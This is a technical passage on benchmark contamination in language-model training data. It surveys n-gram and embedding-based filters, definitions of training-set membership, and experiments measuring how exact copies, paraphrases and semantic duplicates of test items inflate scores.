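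Translating a test question usually removes every text match. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a group of open models, says that its 8-gram search will not find translated or paraphrased benchmark items. Developers who translate training text themselves can filter it before translating. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which translated English documents into 36 languages, did this for one experiment but did not filter the publicly released version.

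A search can also miss exact copies if developers don't apply it widely enough. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers filtered their training data against only four internal test sets. They later found that 27.1% of the items in a Russian benchmark of attack prompts overlapped with the training data, because they had trained on material from the benchmark's source. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets. Olmo 3's developers had a 13-gram filter and had reported results on ZebraLogic. They have since fixed the error.

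### Filters for recent models

Spiesberger and colleagues also compared what developers disclosed about their filters in nine model releases. Nearly all the methods match text, and those with a stated size use n-grams of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions comparing meaning, and it gives no details. Olmo 3's filter has further steps, but they apply only to text that shares a 13-gram with a test item, so they would miss a copy with the changes spread out, like the last version of the farmer question.

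Recent papers still use GPT-3's 13-gram threshold. *MiST* (2026), a study of training models for cybersecurity, removes a training example if it contains even one matching 13-gram. *Tmax* (2026), which trains models to work in a computer's command line, applies the same test to task descriptions, with 13-grams counted in tokens. It found no overlap between its training tasks and two benchmarks.

K2-Horizon's developers searched for items from 208 benchmarks, but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. The highest contamination rate they found was 0.026% of the documents in one dataset. That figure doesn't show how many test items are seen, because even a tiny share of a large dataset's documents can contain a whole benchmark.

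Anthropic describes three filters in its system card (a published report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4.5:

- For short questions, it removed documents containing five or more exact question-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- For longer items, it removed documents with more than 40% of their 20-grams in common with an evaluation.
- It removed documents containing a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that benchmark designers include so that developers can find and exclude their material.

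These filters missed some questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one case the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data. It noted that differences in formatting can also make its filters miss a document. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a web page summarising the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has since used a filter that detects copies of images.

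NVIDIA's filter for its latest Nemotron models also compares meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that uses both n-grams (here, runs of 8 and 13 words) and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. For each benchmark question, the most similar training examples go to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.75 to the question's or they share at least half of its n-grams. That model judges how serious the overlap is, and the developers remove the worst cases. A reworded question can therefore reach the judge even if it shares no 8-gram with the original, whereas filters that match text alone catch few such rewordings.

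### Formal definitions of membership

Researchers who study what models memorise have tried to define exactly when a text is in a training set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, use a definition based on n-grams. A sequence of tokens *x* is a member of a training set *D* if

n-grams(*x*) ∩ n-grams(*y*) ≠ ∅ for at least one *y* ∈ *D*.

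In other words, *x* shares at least one n-gram with some training text. GPT-3's labelling rule has this form but uses words instead of tokens. If *n* is the full length of *x*, only a complete copy of *x* counts as a match.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can reproduce text that is not a member of the training data under this definition. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models on the rest.

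The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. A stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, reduced this to about 1%. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the sequences that the models still completed and found near-duplicates of all of them in the original training data. As the filter became stricter, a larger share of the completed sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that n-gram rules miss near-copies than that models can reproduce text that was not in their training data in any form.

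They also showed that a developer could deliberately exploit the definition. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens in every copy with random ones. After this training, even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, completed the original text word for word. Another method, training on short chunks of the text, mostly failed. A dishonest developer could use the more successful methods to train on a benchmark without being caught by an n-gram search. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because someone needs the test items to make the damaged copies.

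*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) instead defines membership by closeness. Given a measure *d* of the difference between two sequences and a tolerance *ε*, a sequence *s* is a member of *D* if *D* contains a sequence *y* of the same length with *d*(*y*, *s*) ≤ *ε*. With *ε* = 0, only verbatim copies count.

Under this definition, it no longer matters where the changes fall. Let *d* be the number of positions at which two texts have different words. All three altered versions of the farmer question then differ from the original by 5, so any one of them makes the original a member if *ε* is 5, and none does if *ε* is 4. But the version with its sentences swapped differs at all 30 positions. A measure that allowed for reordering would handle that case, though someone would still have to choose the measure and the tolerance.

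Cooper and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' paper as an example of work that treats a model's ability to reproduce text as unreliable evidence of memorization. They respond that near-duplicates are effectively members, because the model has seen the content. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they found their near-duplicates by searching for inexact matches, within an edit distance of 20. But they doubt that a better measure of distance would solve the whole problem. They think a definition of membership must also consider what the people preparing the data knew, since nobody could have made the damaged copies without the original.

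A model can also complete a text because the wording is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it. They therefore count a passage as memorised only if the model is more likely to produce it than nearly all comparable text from outside its training data.

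## Is a question unseen if only its answer, or only its wording, was in training?

A text search can flag a test item because the training data contains its question, its answer or both. A model that trained on both can memorise the pair. A model that saw only the question has no answer to recall, and a match on the answer alone may be a word as common as "India". Researchers have measured how often each kind of exposure happens and how much it raises scores.

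### Repeated questions and repeated answers

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compares the training and test sets of three collections of factual questions. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. Each collection is split randomly into training and test data, and no question appears word for word in both, so every test question is unseen by the traditional standard.

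Let (*q*, *a*) be a test question and its set of accepted answers. Lewis and colleagues defined two kinds of overlap:

- **Answer overlap.** Some training item (*q*′, *a*′) has at least one accepted answer in common with the test item, so *a* ∩ *a*′ ≠ ∅. The two questions may be unrelated.
- **Question overlap.** Some training question is a paraphrase of *q* and has the same answer.

Question overlap therefore means that the model saw both the question, possibly reworded, and its answer in training. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" overlaps with the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall", and the answer to both is Bob Geldof.

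A program can find answer overlap by comparing answers while ignoring capitalisation, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Lewis and colleagues didn't trust a program to recognise paraphrases, so they had people check 1,000 random items from each test set. For each item, the annotators saw up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer and marked any that asked the same thing. When two annotators labelled the same 100 items, they agreed on 93%. Hartill and colleagues later automated this kind of comparison with a score that combines question and answer similarity.

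| Share of test items with... | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a repeated answer (answer overlap) | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| a repeated question (question overlap) | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

Most of the repeated questions were easy to recognise. In a check of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. TriviaQA has a high rate of answer overlap partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 wordings of the answer to each question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so there are more chances for a match.

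### What the overlap did to scores

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, new questions with a repeated answer, and new questions with new answers. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions items in each group for which three of the systems gave an answer that exactly matched an accepted one.

| System | All items | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
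|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART was fine-tuned on the training questions and answered without retrieving any documents. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) retrieved 100 Wikipedia documents before answering. The nearest-neighbour system found the training question most similar to the test question and returned that question's answer, so it could only give answers that appeared in the training set.

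BART's headline score comes almost entirely from repeated questions. They make up 32.5% of the items. Another 31.1% (63.6% minus 32.5%) share only an answer, and the remaining 36.4% share neither. Weighting BART's three scores by these shares gives

0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 ≈ 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43

Repeated questions contribute about 86% of that total. The reported score, 26.5, is slightly higher because Lewis and colleagues calculated it on all 3,610 test items but checked only 1,000 of them for repeated questions. The score on a random sample of that size would typically differ from the full score by about a point. The same sum falls short of the reported score for the other six systems, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. This suggests that the sampled items were slightly harder than the rest, perhaps because fewer of them were repeats.

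The nearest-neighbour system scored slightly higher than BART on Natural Questions and TriviaQA (28.9 against 26.7 on TriviaQA), but lower on WebQuestions (26.4 against 27.4). An overall score in this range therefore doesn't show that a model can do more than look up answers from its training questions.

Memorisation may not explain the whole gap between the groups. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, are likely to be in the training set, which leaves rarer answers in the last group. FiD's score also fell by half between the first group and the last, even though it could retrieve passages from Wikipedia. T5-11B, a much larger model that answered from memory, scored 9.4% on the last group. It had presumably learned some of the answers in pretraining, which the overlap labels don't cover.

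### When a shared answer is a common one

The overlapping answers that Lewis and colleagues list include "2011", "India" and "8". Sharing such an answer arguably isn't leakage, because a training question whose answer is "India" doesn't reveal which other questions have that answer. If a shared answer were enough to make a question seen, a model trained on one question answered "yes" and one answered "no" would have seen every yes-or-no question.

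Lewis and colleagues describe answering these items as classification, because the model only has to choose from answers that appeared in its training data. They don't claim that the items leak, but training on those answers can still raise a score, since a model can learn which ones are usually correct.

Teney and van den Hengel (2016) measured this advantage in *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering*. They rearranged a dataset of multiple-choice questions about pictures so that every test item contained at least one word missing from all the training questions and answers. Their baseline model scored 48.3% when an unseen word was in the question and 40.3% when one was in the correct answer. People found the two groups about equally hard, scoring 94.2% and 92.6%.

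When Teney and van den Hengel hid both the question and the picture, the model still chose the right option out of four 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when the correct answer contained an unseen word. Much of the benefit of familiar answers therefore came from knowing which options tend to be right. These words were unseen only in the sense that they were missing from the training questions and answers. The model represented words with vectors learned from Wikipedia and news text, so it had some information about many of them.

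A shared answer is stronger evidence of leakage when it is long and unusual, as translations often are, but some translations are stock phrases. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) examined a benchmark for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. The German translations of 16 of its 50 test items also appeared in the training data. Thirteen of those were short medical instructions, such as "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), which occurs 87 times in training.

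Five models scored between 60.3 and 83.8 BLEU on the 16 items and between 30.9 and 39.2 on the other 34. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference translation. Toutou and colleagues attribute the gap to memorised translations. One of the 16 items supports this explanation, because its hieroglyphs had no overlap with any training text, but it is only one case. On average, the hieroglyphs in the 16 items overlapped with training texts much more than those in the other 34 did (0.883 against 0.543), so the models had often trained on something like the question as well as the answer. Short formulas may also be easier to translate.

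Toutou and colleagues also tried copying translations from the training data. A program that was shown the correct translation and chose the closest one in the training data scored 81.8 on the 16 items. A program that had to choose by comparing the source texts scored 22.0. Having an answer in the training data helps a system little if it can't match that answer to the right question.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) searched their pretraining text for test items and removed any they found from their tests. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on that text, then continued training copies of each model with test items from a 2023 translation competition mixed in. Some copies got only the original sentences, some only the translations, and some both together.

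Training on both parts together raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller model's by about 9. Training on translations alone produced smaller gains, and not for every language. Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on the 2024 competition, whose items they had not added to the training data. The models trained on only one part of each item improved by about the same amount on both competitions, so little of their improvement came from the particular items they had trained on.

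These results support the objection about common answers. Even a full translation, which is far more specific than "2011", helped the models little when it appeared without its source. But the experiment covers only translation, and the translations appeared in training as ordinary text. Lewis and colleagues' models, by contrast, trained on answers to other questions and could learn which answers were common.

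### Questions that appear without answers

Web text commonly contains test questions without their answers. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched for test questions in C4, the 156-billion-token web corpus Google used to train its T5 models. They used "input-and-label" contamination for questions that appeared with their answers and "input" contamination for questions that appeared alone. They counted exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

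For tasks such as summarisation, Dodge and colleagues searched for the text a model should produce. They found 15.49% of the reference summaries from XSum, a news benchmark, and 24.88% of the short summaries from another benchmark, TIFU. They classify these matches as input-and-label contamination, but they searched only for the summaries, so the figures don't show whether the original documents appeared alongside them.

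For classification tasks, Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the inputs. The highest and lowest rates both came from QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 53.6% of QNLI's sentences but only 1.8% of its questions. QNLI is built from Wikipedia, which is also a major source of text in C4. Dodge and colleagues considered unlabelled inputs from a training set generally harmless for classification, but warned that such inputs could make few-shot and zero-shot results misleading, though they did not test this.

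More recent collections contain both kinds. *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to sort the benchmark items it had labelled "dirty" by whether the answer appeared there too.

| Text collection | Question with its answer | Question without its answer | Coincidental match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 77.0% | 18.1% | 3.1% |
| DCLM-baseline | 84.7% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Common Crawl, early 2025 | 64.2% | 30.2% | 3.0% |

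The first column combines answers in the benchmark's own format with answers in ordinary prose. For example, one document restated a question about what a red-tailed hawk would swoop down on as a statement that it would choose a gecko. A document in the second column might include a question about measuring distances between galaxies, with all four options but no sign of which was correct.

These searches start from the question, so they can't count answers that appear alone.

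### Whether exposure to questions counts as contamination

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. Under this definition, training on test questions without their answers usually isn't contamination. Palavalli and colleagues call such training transductive learning, an older term for methods that use unlabelled test data during training. They make an exception for tests of how well a model predicts text, because in those tests the text is also the answer.

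Answers without questions count as contamination in their taxonomy if the answers are informative on their own. A leaked summary would count, but a list of labels such as "positive" and "negative" might not.

Researchers tested several kinds of exposure on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They pretrained it further on test items, then fine-tuned it on a separate training set. For comparison, they repeated the process with similar items from outside the test set. In some summarisation runs, they removed the document and kept the summary. In some question-answering runs, they removed the passage but kept the question and answer.

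The table gives exact-match scores for the two question-answering benchmarks. For the others, it gives ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The Children's Book Test has multiple-choice questions about stories, and SAMSum has summaries of chat conversations.

| Benchmark | No extra pretraining | Whole test items | Whole similar items | Test items, part removed | Similar items, part removed |
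|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 41.8 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 | 44.6 |
| Children's Book Test | 19.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| XSum | 19.8 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| SAMSum | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

Training on the summaries alone did not raise either summarisation score, which agrees with Kocyigit and colleagues' result for translations. On SQuAD, training on whole test items raised the score only one point more than training on similar items, so most of the gain came from exposure to that kind of material. On the Children's Book Test, the difference was eight points.

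With the passage removed, training on the test questions and answers gave a higher score than training on similar ones for the Children's Book Test, but a lower score for SQuAD. The mismatch in format may have mattered more than the leaked answers, since the model had to use a passage in the final test but not in training.

None of these runs isolates exposure to a question without its answer. Such exposure is also hard to define for reading comprehension, because a passage that appears without its question can still contain the words of the answer.

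### Training on unlabelled test text

Classification is a simpler case, because the input is a text and the answer is a separate label. Some benchmarks, such as RAFT, publish their test texts without labels. RAFT's designers encourage researchers to pretrain on those texts before fine-tuning on 50 labelled examples. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tests whether such pretraining inflates scores.

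For each of 25 classification tasks, Dubey drew a test set and an equally large set of other texts from the same source. He gave BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, extra pretraining on one set or the other, without labels. He then fine-tuned each model on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and measured its accuracy on the test set. The inflation is the average value of

accuracy after pretraining on the test texts − accuracy after pretraining on the other texts

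Extra pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Replacing those texts with the test texts changed accuracy by −0.39 to +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. The extra pretraining had made the models familiar with that type of text, and whether it included the test items made no measurable difference.

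Dubey then ran a zero-shot version, with no labelled examples in the test, on Mistral 7B, a larger model. He pretrained it on whole prompts, including the instructions and the list of possible labels. Again, pretraining on the test prompts gave no advantage over pretraining on similar ones.

Kocyigit and colleagues found much the same for translation, where training on the original sentences alone did not consistently inflate scores. A rule that counts an item as seen because its question was in training can therefore flag items whose scores are not inflated. Tests that infer contamination from a model's behaviour can have the same problem. On one task, Dubey applied such a test to the model trained on unlabelled test prompts, and it indicated contamination (*p* = 0.015) even though the model's accuracy was not inflated.

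Repeated sampling was important to these findings. Dubey drew new samples for each task 20 to 100 times. He calculated that, in one setting of the main experiment, a study with only one sample per task would have had a 47% chance of finding a significant effect in either direction.

The experiments don't cover exposure during a model's original pretraining, or tasks that compare two texts, such as natural language inference. Dubey also warns that training on unlabelled test text can make comparisons between models unfair. A model trained on a benchmark's texts may score several points higher than one trained on nothing like them, because it has adapted to that type of text. That lead may disappear on real tasks that use other kinds of text.

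## Is a question unseen if training held the same problem in other words?

Most of the searches described so far look for a test item's original wording. Training data can also contain semantic duplicates, which are items that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. The two questions about air pressure whose answer is "barometer" are an example.

Lewis and colleagues had people look for reworded questions, but people can't compare thousands of test items with millions of training items. Researchers therefore use two automatic methods. One compares embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that NVIDIA's filter also uses. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v*:

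cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Two texts with the same meaning should have an embedding similarity close to 1, and two unrelated texts close to 0. Comparing millions of pairs takes little compute, because a computer makes each embedding only once. But texts on the same topic also score highly. According to a post on the website of Arena, which ranks chatbots, embedding similarity did not reliably distinguish a reworded question about American history from other questions in the same subject.

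The other method uses a language model to judge whether the two texts pose the same problem. A good model makes finer distinctions than a similarity score, but running it on every pair would take far too much computation. Recent studies usually combine the two methods, using embeddings to pick out candidate pairs and a language model to decide which ones match.

### Items that a model is unlikely to have memorised

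Hartill and colleagues used embeddings alone. Their test datasets were already unseen under dataset disjointness, but pairs like the barometer questions showed that a model might still recall some answers. For a test item *e* and a training item *t*, they calculated

sim(*e*, *t*) = [cos(*e*<sup>q</sup>, *t*<sup>q</sup>) + cos(*e*<sup>a</sup>, *t*<sup>a</sup>)] / 2 × 100

where *q* is the question with any passage or options, and *a* is the answer. Suppose two questions have a similarity of 0.62 and their answers have a similarity of 0.90. The score is (0.62 + 0.90) / 2 × 100 = 76.

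An item passed the first filter if its score with the most similar training item was below 60, so the item in this example would fail. The researchers chose that threshold by reading the ten most similar pairs for each test dataset at several possible values. At 60, they found no pair in which the training item could supply the test answer. The most similar remaining pair for QASC, which scored 59.92, matched "What must be done to classify minerals?" (answer: "scratch them") with an artificial arithmetic problem (answer: "scratchification").

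Questions and answers have equal weight, so two items with identical answers reach 60 if their questions have a similarity of 0.2. An identical question can pass the filter if its answer is different enough. Hartill and colleagues let such questions through on purpose, because they were looking for memorization that would raise a model's test score, and recalling a different answer would lower it.

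Two items can therefore score high without posing the same problem. One question in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that involves numbers, asks which kind of household was second most common in a certain place. A training question asks much the same about another place, with a different passage and figures. Both answers are "non-families", and the pair scores 94.40. A model that memorized the training answer could get the test question right without reading the passage.

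As a further precaution, the researchers removed any item whose answer shared a word with the most similar training item. They called the remaining items "unmemorisable", meaning unlikely to be memorisable from the fine-tuning data. The similarity filter reduced DROP from 3,277 items to 867, and the word filter reduced it to 652. The starting figure already excluded duplicates and items with numeric answers. Small numbers are such common answers that the filters would have removed a disproportionate share of the numeric items.

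### The same items before and after

Researchers often measure the effect of contamination by comparing a model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the clean subset, but the two sets contain different questions, and one may be harder. Hartill and colleagues instead scored two models on the same unmemorisable items. Both models started from BART and trained on the question-answering datasets used for UnifiedQA. The second also trained on two synthetic datasets designed to teach simple numerical reasoning, with questions such as which football team had the fewest field-goal yards.

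No unmemorisable item closely resembled anything in the added data, so recall of specific answers was unlikely to explain any improvement. The researchers did not need to search BART's pretraining data, because any item that appeared there would have given both models the same advantage.

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three training runs, for the two datasets that improved significantly. F1 reflects how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

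| Test items | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, all | 40.2 | 46.5 | 15.7% |
| DROP, unmemorisable | 41.7 | 45.5 | 9.0% |
| ROPES, all | 41.2 | 51.9 | 26.1% |
| ROPES, unmemorisable | 41.9 | 52.6 | 25.7% |

In ROPES, readers apply a general statement to a new situation, often to decide which of two things is higher or lower. When the researchers kept only the unmemorisable items, the gain on ROPES hardly changed, but the gain on DROP fell from 6.3 points to 3.8, so memorisation may explain some of DROP's original gain. Four datasets that don't depend on numerical reasoning showed no significant change.

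The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for DROP's gain on unmemorisable items runs from about 0.5 to 7.0 points. The experiment also doesn't show what kind of learning, other than recall, produced the gain. Some of the added data was designed to resemble DROP in vocabulary and reasoning, so practice with similar questions could explain part of the gain. This explanation is less likely for ROPES.

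In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Hartill counts a question as "compositional" only if the model is unlikely to answer it by recalling the answer to a similar training example or by finding a single document.

### Training on rephrased test items

*Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* looked for reworded test items that happened to be in the training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained a 13-billion-parameter model on test items they had reworded or translated. It scored 85.9 on the broad multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, level with GPT-4, a far stronger model. They found similar effects on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks.

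Because the rewritten items passed n-gram filters, Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step search called the "LLM decontaminator". For each test item, it retrieves the *k* training items with the most similar embeddings. A strong model, such as GPT-4, then labels each pair "True" if the training item might be a rewording of the test item. Since the number of candidates is fixed, the search doesn't need a similarity threshold like Hartill and colleagues' 60, but it misses any duplicate ranked below the top *k*.

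The experiment was a poor guide to ordinary models because their developers don't rewrite whole benchmarks for training. Researchers needed access to a recent model's training data to find out how often semantic duplicates occur naturally and how much they matter.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues had that access with Olmo 3. They also looked for more than rewordings, counting a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A training problem can therefore count if it asks for more than the test item, but not if it asks for less.

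They made embeddings of a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data used to fine-tune its instruction-following version. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text and took two days on eight graphics processors. They compared it with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, short Python exercises for beginners
- CodeForces, problems from programming competitions
- MuSR, long murder mysteries with two suspects
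- ZebraLogic, puzzles that require matching people with attributes such as colours and pets

A manual check of the closest matches turned up no duplicates for MuSR, and many exact copies but few reworded ones for ZebraLogic. For MBPP and CodeForces, Gemini 3 Flash compared each problem with up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

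They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and 100% of the MBPP problems. Embedding similarity alone would not have identified duplicates reliably. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60–85% were.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their percentages as lower bounds because they sampled the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. They checked the judge against 190 pairs labelled by hand, and it identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. But it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP duplicates in which the training problem required more than the test item.

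False alarms could inflate the percentages. The first judge wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated candidates more than 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994. The second judge was meant to remove such errors. Also, about 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, and a 5% error rate couldn't produce a figure that high.

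Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several developers' filters on the duplicate pairs they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for benchmark items, which may have removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch before the search began. Even so, a clean result from a text filter is very weak evidence that the data contains no semantic duplicates.

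### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field: TrueDetective (other mystery stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

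The researchers made their own duplicates so that they would know their quality. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts that determines the culprit, so they generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they had a model write different Python solutions, then ran tests to check that the code worked. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the training examples.

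The table shows accuracy in percent. Ranges cover different ways of making the duplicates or choosing the similar items.

| Training and test | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies: copied half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies: other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates: duplicated half | 85.7–87.5 | 28.0–39.2 | 55.1 |
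| Semantic duplicates: other half | 86.0–87.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 53.6 |
| Similar items that weren't duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Control benchmark, no extra training | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Control benchmark, after semantic duplicates | 28.3–29.8 | 49.3–50.7 | 67.0 |

The result is clearest on MuSR, where training on semantic duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. Accuracy rose just as much on the other half. Scores on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that training on duplicates of some items helps with the benchmark's other items but not with related benchmarks.

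TrueDetective is a weak control, however. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before the extra training, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show. ARC-Challenge is also a weak control, because its science questions have little in common with logic puzzles.

Training on semantic duplicates did not raise accuracy on ZebraLogic. Most versions of the duplicates left it almost unchanged, and the version that combined all three kinds of alteration lowered it by 8.5 to 8.9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the altered puzzles and their worked solutions had drifted too far from the originals. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half of the benchmark, which is an unusual starting point.

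Semantic duplicates helped on both halves of MBPP, whereas exact copies helped mainly on the copied half. But the HumanEval score also rose, by nearly 12 points, so the model may have become better at writing short Python functions in general. The new solutions included an explanatory comment above each line of code, which could have made them more useful for training than exact copies.

### Duplicates or practice?

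Training on similar items that weren't duplicates produced no comparable gain on any of the three benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication caused the gains and that a shared topic was not enough. The MuSR results don't fully support this. The most similar items in the training data had an embedding similarity of only about 0.4 to the mysteries, and none was a mystery problem, so training on them tested the effect of loosely related text.

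The half with no duplicates provides a better comparison. Accuracy there rose by 20 points, even though the mysteries added to training were all different from the ones in that half. Learning how to work through such stories seems to have mattered more than seeing the same story in other words. This kind of gain comes from practice on the test task and doesn't require duplicates.

If an evaluator removed every MuSR item with a semantic duplicate in training, the remaining items would be unseen under this definition, but the model would still score higher on them because it had trained on duplicates of the removed items.

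### A more realistic dose

In the half-benchmark experiments, the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with a proportion of duplicates based on their search. For MBPP, about 40% of the pairs in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates. That gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

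They applied this rate to MuSR. They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and mixed the resulting 500 examples with 9,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned three base models on this mixture. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the same models on 10,000 ordinary examples and on a mixture with 500 exact copies in place of the semantic duplicates. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the training data.

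| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries raised accuracy on those mysteries by 13 to 17 points. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on mysteries that had no duplicates in training, and all three of these differences are statistically significant. Training on exact copies led to much stronger recall. The two Qwen models scored 99.2% and 100% on the mysteries they had trained on.

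Olmo 3's result is less solid than the headline figure suggests. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference on the other mysteries. Part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The dose of duplicates is also unrealistic in some respects. It comes from beginners' Python exercises, which are common in training data, while Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, one in every 20 training examples was a murder mystery. The experiment shows that a few duplicates per item can matter when many items from one benchmark have them, but it doesn't establish how much natural duplicates have raised any published score.

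### When is a shared algorithm a duplicate?

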